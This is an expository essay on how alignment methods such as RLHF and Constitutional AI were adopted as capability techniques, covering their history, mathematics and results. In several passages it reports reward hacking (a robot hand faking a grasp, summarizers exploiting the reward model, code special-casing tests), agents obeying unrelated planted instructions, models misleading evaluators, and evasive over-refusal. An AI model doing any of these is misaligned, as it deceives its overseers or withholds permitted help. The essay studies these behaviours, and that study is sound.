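# Alignment Techniques Repeatedly Adopted as Capability Techniques

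## Alignment research, capability research and how the pattern can be tested

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, including where those people cannot easily check the result. Capability research concerns how well a system can perform tasks, whatever purpose it serves. People in the field often present the two as independent or as rivals. Eric Chu disputes this in *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* by listing projects that advance both. The past decade's research gives some support to Chu's view, since several methods first proposed to make AI safer or easier to supervise have become standard tools for making it more capable and easier to sell. Such a method counts as absorbed once developers use it mainly to raise performance or product quality.

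The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model against a reward learned from human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, with people choosing between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. They presented the work partly as a response to worries about AI systems whose objectives diverge from human values. OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to those of full-size GPT-3. OpenAI then used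 the method in ChatGPT. The claim at issue is that laboratories have repeatedly adopted techniques from safety research to improve performance, with RLHF as one example.

### How a language model is trained

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers run a very large body of writing through the model and adjust its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, pretrained their models on 400 billion tokens, mostly filtered web pages and books, with Python code making up about a tenth. A model fresh from this stage continues text and does not follow instructions, as the researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Given a question, it may produce an answer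 or five more questions, since web pages contain both. Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from helping the person who typed the request.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and the GPT-3 project shows its classic form. Contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which output a person would prefer. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes an answer, the second model gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used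 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The algorithm works with any source of scores, such as a person, another AI model or a program that runs computer code, and much of the difference between post-training methods is in which source they use. Whatever the source, training raises the score itself, so a model can end up scoring well without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure, a failure called reward hacking. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from post-training.

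### Where alignment ends and capability begins

The definition of "alignment" affects how much of the pattern is a discovery and how much is a matter of words. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator when it "is trying to do" what the operator wants. This definition covers motives but not knowledge or ability. An AI that buys someone apples because it doesn't know they prefer oranges is still aligned under this definition, and correcting its information would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system.

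Other researchers use "alignment" differently. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings in the machine-learning literature. "Takeover avoidance" concerns what a powerful AI optimizes for, and "social judiciousness" concerns the effects of AI on society. The third, "task reliability", counts a system as misaligned wherever its output falls short of the most competent output possible. In this sense, aligning a system is the same as improving it. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with a chess program. Its makers want it to win, so a program that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned. A reply to the post points out that the overlap is mostly one-way, since faster chips, better optimizers and the Transformer (the network design behind today's language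 models) all advanced capability without advancing alignment.

If alignment means task reliability, the claim that alignment methods turn into capability methods is true by definition. The claim is substantive only if alignment covers more than doing the task well, so the clause about people who cannot easily check the result is important. For example, a coding system could pass every test by writing a special case for each one. Its owner wanted a working program and may not discover the problem for months. A model that solves more mathematics problems is more capable, whether it is used for teaching or cheating.

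Measurements support the worry about definitions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran dozens of models through ordinary capability tests and found the single component that accounted for most of the variation in their results. They then compared how models ranked on that component with how they ranked on safety tests. For MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two tests commonly used to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlations among chat models were 78.7% and 62.1%. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure the two alignment tests were barely distinguishable from capability tests. But both record which answers people, or a model standing in for people, prefer. That is close to task reliability, and people tend to prefer answers from smarter models.

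Tests designed to measure alignment separately from capability find that the two differ, at least in the narrow sense of whether an agent keeps to its assignment. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested AI agents working at a computer's command line, where some instructions in the environment were relevant to the task and others were unrelated. GPT-5.5 solved 73% of tasks on a standard benchmark but scored only 23% on the alignment test, because it often finished the task but also carried out the unrelated instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70% of the benchmark tasks and scored 72% on the alignment test. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) analyzed the variance between models on its own alignment measure. Capability accounted for 43% of the variance on one set of tasks and 50% on another, while a component independent of capability accounted for 39% on both, though the statistical support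 for that component was borderline on the first set. Neither paper studies behavior close to an AI takeover.

### Reward models, oversight, side effects and taxes

A reward model is a model trained to score outputs, which developers use as the target of training or to choose among samples. The second model in the GPT-3 project was one. Christiano and colleagues had already given the basic recipe, which borrows a statistical rule for turning pairwise choices into scores. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two outputs, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

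$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a lead of one point raises it to about 73% for the higher-scoring output. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly gives the odds of a win. Using a reward model saves human labor because, once trained, it can score any number of outputs that no person has looked at.

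Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Any company with a labelling budget has the first problem, but more money for labellers does not obviously solve the second, because it concerns the supervisors' competence. Bowman and colleagues tried a very simple approach, letting people question an unreliable chat assistant while they worked on tasks too hard for either alone. The pairs did substantially better than the assistant by itself and better than the people without help.

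Safety work can also raise capability by accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call such a gain a capability externality. For example, a researcher can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, which also advances its general capability. The researcher could instead work on honesty, or on calibration, so that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that training on user preferences has the same problem, because "users prefer smarter models". They ask safety researchers to report a method's effect on capability alongside its effect on safety. They think capability gains have a mixed effect on safety and are not bad in themselves.

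An alignment tax is the performance a developer loses, or the extra cost it takes on, by using a safer method. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides it into lost performance, the expense of development and the delay before release. He suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If the safer model must write two answers and keep the better one to match a less safe model, it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100%. Ouyang and colleagues encountered an alignment tax when RLHF made their models worse at some reading-comprehension and translation tests, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates back in.

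The tax can also be negative, meaning that the safer method performs better. Askell and colleagues added fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant to the start of their models' input, then tested the models on Python exercises. The conversations made the smaller models do worse, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On a word-prediction test, the same text made models of every size do slightly worse. So the sign of the tax can change with the task and the size of the model. It also depends on the baseline, as one commenter argued in response to *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a post that uses RLHF as an example. RLHF may well improve on a raw pretrained model, but the commenter doubted that dropping the preference for harmless answers and training only for helpfulness would reduce capability. Compared with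 a model trained only for helpfulness, the safety part of RLHF could still have a positive tax.

### Four questions for every case

The label "safety method" covers very different histories, and four questions help to sort them.

1. What did the original authors say the method was for? The best evidence is the first paper, since later recollections may follow the method's reputation. Even first papers can give mixed answers. Christiano and colleagues cite the danger of misaligned objectives, but they also want to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose goals are hard to specify, which is a capability aim.

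2. Did the method exist earlier without a safety motive? If it did, alignment researchers may have improved or popularized something that was coming anyway. Christiano and colleagues cite ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, the oldest from 2011. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that search engines, recommender systems and advertising systems also make use of human feedback.

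3. What do its adopters say they use it for? Companies' technical reports and product announcements are the main evidence, and they need some care. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety advances, and a company that does this will describe a performance tool as a safety measure. Commercial motives do sometimes appear in plain view. Chu, writing mainly for capability researchers, lists among the benefits of alignment work that it "can enable the launch of products".

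4. Which part of the safety purpose survived adoption? A laboratory can keep a technique and drop the problem that prompted it. If researchers design a way to supervise answers that no person can check, and a company then uses it only on mathematics problems with known solutions, the machinery has survived and the purpose has not. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. That could be true even if parts of those protocols were in daily use.

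Examining only the alignment methods that were adopted as capability techniques would not show how common such adoption is, because those methods were selected for their success. The comparison also needs safety methods that laboratories had ample opportunity to adopt for performance but did not.

The two competing explanations for the pattern are entanglement and incentives. The entanglement explanation is that better supervision makes any system better at tasks, so methods that improve alignment tend to improve capability too. The incentives explanation is that laboratories adopt the safety methods that are profitable and leave the rest.

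## Learning from human preferences, from safety proposal to ChatGPT

### Preference learning before 2017

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well a program is doing. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no such score. Researchers were asking people to rate or compare a program's behavior years before OpenAI took up the idea. Christiano and colleagues cite earlier projects that include training the controller of a prosthesis, steering a dialogue system, designing animations and breeding new styles of play in Super Mario. These are practical engineering problems, and Christiano and colleagues attribute no safety motive to any of them.

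The statistical rule for turning comparisons into scores is older still, and comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) traces its reward model to research on ranking search results, some of which used the links people clicked as training data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach back to revealed preference theory, in which economists infer people's goals from their choices.

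The earlier work lacked scale. Two of the closest precursors, from 2012 and 2014, dealt with small problems and with machines that had four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). They also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Another project from 2012 used simulated judgments instead of human ones. Christiano and colleagues worked on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games with no hand-coded features. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) likewise describes their paper as extending existing preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks.

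Alignment researchers made learning from human preferences work on hard problems, though they did not invent it. It is hard to say how long that would have taken without them. By Christiano's own account, most machine-learning researchers before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, but he also thinks somebody would have done it sooner or later.

### The 2017 experiments

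The 2017 work had an explicit safety motive. If an engineer writes a simple reward for a robot that scrambles eggs, the robot may score highly without doing what anyone wanted. In its announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI wrote that one step towards safe AI was to "remove the need for humans to write goal functions". It presented the project, carried out with DeepMind's safety team, as representative of its own safety team's work.

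The program begins by acting at random. People compare clips of its behavior, and their choices improve the reward model, which in turn improves the program. The program's new behavior then provides new clips to compare. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked people to compare the clips on which the models disagreed most. This method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

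Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the program performed nearly as well with 700 comparisons as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. At Enduro, a driving game, the program beat the same learning algorithm trained on the true score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking other cars, but it never got past the first level of Qbert.

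The backflip experiment went further, because the task had no reward function. The researchers themselves compared clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and after about 900 comparisons it could flip, land upright and flip again. This took less than an hour of human time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. The robot trained on that reward could flip, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant".

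Human feedback had also become cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a training run on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and, at the US minimum wage, about $36 in labor. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment.

The researchers ran into two problems that recurred in later projects. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play and captured only part of the goal. In another experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, but the fix depended on someone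 noticing the trick.

### How the algorithm works on a language model

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended the method from robots to text. Their version had three parts, and OpenAI kept all three in its later projects.

Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons by asking their labelers to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

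Next comes the reward model. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, scores of 2 for answer A and 1 for answer B imply a probability of $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1})$, or about 0.73, that a person prefers A. Only the difference counts, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. If $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected, training minimizes the average over all comparisons of

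$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}$$

In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if they chose B. In the second case, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

The last part is reinforcement learning. If the reward model's score is the only target, the writing falls apart. Ziegler and colleagues tried this with a model that they were training to continue stories in a positive mood, and it produced strings of words like "easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

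$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model writes the answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the model in training, and $\beta$ scales the penalty for the difference between them. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become twenty times as likely loses $0.1 \times \ln 20$, or about 0.3 points. The average of the logarithm over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ziegler and colleagues took this KL penalty from research by Natasha Jaques and others, who had used it to train models that write music and dialogue.

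The penalty also determines what perfect training would produce. Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible policy as

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model writes two answers equally often, and their rewards are 2 and 1. If $\beta$ is 1, the ideal model writes the better answer 2.7 times as often as the other. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Under this formula, RLHF only reweights what the original model could already write, so an answer that had zero probability before still has zero probability. Reweighting can still turn a model that gives a good answer once in a thousand tries, and is therefore useless as an assistant, into a product that gives one nearly every time.

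The KL penalty is also meant to keep the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers with progressively weaker penalties. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, even as their predicted scores rose. Eventually the scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences, an early measurement of reward hacking in a language model.

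### From Reddit summaries to a product

Christiano had written about the idea in 2015, before working at OpenAI full-time. The plan at OpenAI was to move on to language models quickly, and in mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later led the company's work on GPT-2, helped with a prototype, but it didn't look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined that year, convinced that language was the most important domain for alignment, and in 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models. Christiano and Irving both saw RLHF as a first step. Irving wanted to go on to debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and Christiano wanted to build systems in which AI helps people evaluate AI. All of these schemes require a model to learn from expensive feedback.

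In the team's first language paper, Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They could change its style with 5,000 comparisons. People preferred the trained model's story continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. Summarization needed 60,000 comparisons and went less well. The model became what the researchers call a "smart copier", copying whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% for Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy, and that the model had learned this shortcut from them.

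A coding error in the same project showed how completely the method depends on the reward. The error flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English but was trained to produce the text labelers liked least. The researchers had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

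Ziegler and colleagues called preference learning for language important "both from a capability and safety perspective". On the capability side, they argued that imitation alone does not teach a model to recover from its own mistakes. They gave dialogue as an example of a task whose goal is hard to define without a person taking part. On the safety side, they wanted people and AI systems to be able to discuss complicated judgments in words. People who later used RLHF to build better chatbots were therefore pursuing one of the two purposes its developers had published in 2019.

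Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models and supervised the labelers much more closely, giving them detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. The models trained on human preferences wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage, but most of it remained after the researchers controlled for length. The researchers were motivated partly by long-term worries about misaligned AI. They noted that a made-up fact in a summary is easy to spot, but the mistakes of more powerful systems may not be.

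Christiano describes that paper as polishing the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues trained to follow instructions. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the original team. It was therefore largely the alignment researchers who had developed RLHF, not a separate product department, who carried it into production.

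InstructGPT was also closely tied to OpenAI's business. Most of its prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were implicitly aligning the model to what those customers found valuable. They saw commercial use as useful for alignment research because it showed which techniques worked outside the laboratory. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes ChatGPT's training as the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, starting from a GPT-3.5 model.

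### What the training added

Labelers preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT more strongly, choosing it over GPT-3 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples of good answers. On tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

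All this took very little computation. Ouyang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The supervised stage took only 4.9. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was at that point more cost-effective than training larger models, which gave even a company with no interest in safety a reason to invest in alignment.

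RLHF did impose an alignment tax at first, and the researchers had a particular reason to remove it. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," they wrote, and they feared that developers would then prefer models that were more capable and less aligned. Their remedy, mixing in practice at predicting ordinary text, adds a second term to the training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

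The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the weight of this extra training. With it, the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, but still trailed it on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation. Strengthening the KL penalty instead reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores. Alignment researchers deliberately used the fix to make a safety method attractive to people who care about performance, because they wanted it to be widely adopted.

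Anthropic, a laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff, found that RLHF's effect on capabilities depended on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on both. They then averaged accuracy over seven standard language tests. RLHF lowered the scores of small models, which the researchers call "severe 'alignment taxes'". It raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained only the question, and left them about the same when the prompt also included worked examples. This pattern suggests that RLHF made existing knowledge easier to access, since a few examples in the prompt had much the same effect. RLHF on ordinary conversation also improved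 the scores of models that Anthropic had already trained on computer code, which the researchers attribute to better instruction following.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the cleanest comparison of a large model before and after RLHF. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it, and the researchers concluded that its ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. RLHF greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, where the model had previously been only slightly better than GPT-3.5. Before post-training, GPT-4's confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right, but afterwards the match was much worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat this match, called calibration, as a safety goal, so on this measure a method from alignment research made the model less safe.

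These results limit the claim that RLHF is a capability technique. It made models far more useful to people who type requests and helped larger models on some tests, but it left GPT-4's exam scores unchanged. RLHF would have greatly helped a laboratory attract customers while adding almost nothing to its model's knowledge.

### Whether good examples would have been enough

Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler alternative that trains a model to imitate good answers, without a reward model. Christiano has argued that it works nearly as well as RLHF. On this view, ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues, because the effect came from releasing a conversational model that anyone could use when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Christiano compares two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised training,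 and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF, and calls the difference real but modest. Christiano has a stake in the answer, since other alignment researchers blame RLHF for speeding up AI and a small effect would weaken that criticism.

The published comparisons favor RLHF by more than that. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to a supervised version of the same size about 73% of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues found that the supervised version beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a good prompt, so a large part of the change from text predictor to assistant happened before any reinforcement learning. The kind of examples also mattered, since models they trained on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks with instructions, did worse than the one trained to imitate contractors' answers to realistic requests.

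None of these experiments gave the two methods equal resources. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning followed the supervised stage and also used the labelers' rankings, and nobody spent the same labor on more written answers. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford this comparison for summaries because their data had already taken thousands of hours of labelers' time. The earlier results from Ziegler and colleagues are even less useful. Labelers preferred their RLHF summaries of Reddit posts to the supervised ones 97% to 3%, but the same labelers liked a summary that copied the first three sentences even better.

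A separate argument for comparisons is that people can often recognize good work they could not have produced, such as a backflip, a proof or a difficult piece of code. Stiennon and colleagues expected reward models to scale better than imitation to tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time. Askell and colleagues found some evidence for a related point. When they trained models to tell better outputs from worse ones, models that learned from rankings did much better than models that learned by imitation, and the lead often grew with model size. If the argument holds, supervised training could match RLHF on everyday requests but fall behind on harder ones.

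### Later use, and the safety aims that remain

By 2023 RLHF was used to train GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, and Casper and colleagues describe it as the main way of fine-tuning language models before release. Its role has since narrowed. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, laboratories now use that check as the reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, combined both kinds of reward in its R1 model of January 2025. In the last stage of training, fixed rules scored answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems, and reward models based on preferences scored more open-ended requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference learning is thus still used for matters with no answer key, such as tone, how much to explain and when to refuse, though the preferences increasingly come from other models. The growing share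 of progress that Bengio and colleagues in 2026 attribute to post-training is therefore not all due to RLHF.

The original aim of replacing hand-written goals with human judgments has not changed. Every chat assistant relies on this approach, which is also the part with the most obvious commercial value.

Preventing harm has had a less direct history. During InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user over harmlessness, because prioritizing harmlessness involved design decisions that they left for later. They wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When asked for toxic text, it produced more toxic output than GPT-3. Bai and colleagues made harmlessness a separate training goal and found that it conflicted with helpfulness. A reward model trained on only one of the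 two did much worse than chance at judging the other, though larger models handled a mixture of the two better. For GPT-4, OpenAI added prompts about dangerous requests, along with rewards from a model that checked refusals against written rules, and reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. OpenAI also trained the model to make fewer unnecessary refusals, such as an early version's refusal to say where to find cheap cigarettes.

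The third aim was to prepare for AI systems whose work people cannot judge, and RLHF as laboratories use it does not achieve this. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Casper and colleagues consider the problem fundamental, meaning that no improvement within RLHF would fully remove it. The reward model learns what evaluators approve of, so training rewards a model for misleading them whenever it can. White lines were enough to expose the robot hand, but there is no equivalent for text. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even though they could take as much time as they wanted.

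## AI feedback, from Constitutional AI to rubric rewards

AI feedback means using a model's judgments in training instead of human ones. RLHF's reward model was a step in this direction. Anthropic went further in December 2022 with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), which trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels identifying harmful answers. The only human guidance about harm came from a short list of written principles, called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

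"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" gives four motives for the method. The first was to study how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, because the researchers expected models to match or exceed people at more and more tasks. The second was to train an assistant that explains its objections to harmful requests, since Anthropic's earlier RLHF model often gave canned refusals and could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The third was to make the training goals readable, as nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels. The fourth was to be able to change those goals without collecting new labels each time. Supervising systems whose work people cannot judge is an alignment problem, but any developer would welcome faster iteration and a less evasive product, so the method had commercial appeal from the start.

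### Critique, revision and comparison

The first stage starts from a model trained by RLHF to be helpful, but not to be harmless. The researchers give it a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replies that the hack would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises strongly against the plan and warns of legal trouble. The training example consists of the original question and the rewritten answer, without the critique.

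The researchers wrote 16 such principles, which they admit were ad hoc, and picked one at random for each revision. They ran about 183,000 prompts through four rounds of critique and revision, then trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revised answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, even though the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In an example about shoplifting, the fourth critique objected that frank talk of illegality might be too intense for young children. Large models did about as well when they rewrote the answer without a critique. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. Other researchers were already using similar critiques, including some written to help human judges.

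The second stage is RLHF with a model making the harmlessness comparisons. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one without post-training, reads the conversation, one of 16 principles and the two answers, labeled A and B. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the feedback model gives to A and B become the training targets, so if it puts 80% on A, the target for A is 0.8.

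These graded labels affect how far apart the reward model places the two answers. If $p$ is the target for answer A and $d$ is A's score minus B's, the RLHF loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\left(1-\sigma(d)\right), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{e^{d}}{1+e^{d}}$$

The loss is lowest when $d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a target of 0.8 leads to a gap of about 1.4 points, and a target of 0.99 to a gap of 4.6. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing (chain of thought), its judgments improved, but its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1. The resulting large gaps taught the assistant to give more extreme answers. Constitutional AI solved this by keeping the targets between 40% and 60%, which limits the gap to about 0.4 points.

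The reward model was trained on these AI comparisons about harm and on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still judged helpfulness, the quality that customers care about most.

Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in conversation, making about 18,000 judgments. The models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than Anthropic's RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness, and they were almost never evasive. Chain of thought in the feedback made them slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful. After the first stage alone, the model was less helpful than either RLHF model and more harmful than the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

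The comparison was somewhat unfair to RLHF, however. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the labels used to train the older RLHF model were collected without that instruction and probably rewarded evasiveness. With too much training on AI feedback, models became harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts.

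Bai and colleagues expected the method to have uses beyond harmlessness. They wrote that it could change a model's style, tone or personality, and that a model could probably learn helpfulness without human feedback too. They also warned of dual use, since a method that makes it easier to train models to behave as their creators intend also makes it easier to train malicious ones. Another risk they raised was that developers who needed less human feedback might release systems that people had not properly observed.

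### From harmlessness to general performance

Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested AI feedback on helpfulness as well as harm in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). People preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to a supervised model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback model, and the two methods tied when people compared them directly. For helpful dialogue, the rates were 63% and 64%. Raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model. The labeling model was usually much larger than the model being trained, so some of the benefit may have come from passing on a stronger model's knowledge. But AI feedback also improved on supervised training when the two models were the same size.

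*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University, removed the separate labeler. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 wrote several answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five, and the researchers trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. Over successive rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test judged by a model, rose from about 10% to about 20%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, which may have influenced the judge. Yuan and colleagues argued that human feedback limits how good a model can become and that superhuman agents would need superhuman feedback. Bai and colleagues had also wanted feedback that could keep up with superhuman systems, but to supervise them.

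The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using "the constitutional AI approach" for more general tasks, with DeepSeek-V3 voting on answers and the votes serving as feedback. Where fixed rules could check an answer, DeepSeek used those instead, because rules are hard to exploit. To show that the model was a competent judge, the company tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 87.0, which rose to 89.6 with six votes. The best Claude 3.5 Sonnet result in the comparison was 88.7.

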